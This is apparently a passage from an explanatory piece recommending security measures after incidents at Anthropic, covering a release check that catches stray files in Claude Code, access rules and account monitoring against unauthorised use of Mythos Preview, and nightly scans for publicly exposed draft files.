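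Similarly, a release check uses a program to compare the files in an update with an approved list before the update goes out. Suppose Claude Code normally has 20 files. If a developer accidentally adds a debugging file, the program finds 21 and stops the release until a second person has reviewed the extra file. The comparison takes seconds and does not depend on anyone remembering the leak of 2025. A developer in a hurry might still approve the extra file, so requiring a login for the archive would also have helped.

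The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview is harder to prevent, because outsiders need access to the model for it to help them. Anthropic could not put every partner's staff in a guarded room, but it could have required its suppliers to follow its existing rules for model weights, which allow requests only from an approved device and network location. Such rules do not stop an authorised person from misusing the model or letting a friend use it. To address that, the company needs to watch for unusual patterns, such as a contractor's account suddenly active at all hours, and close accounts as soon as contractors no longer need them.

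Anthropic already had automatic tests that could serve as a template for the website check. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, when its engineers change infrastructure code, these tests can confirm that two machines that should not exchange data still cannot. A similar test could scan for exposed files every night and wake someone if it found a publicly readable draft.
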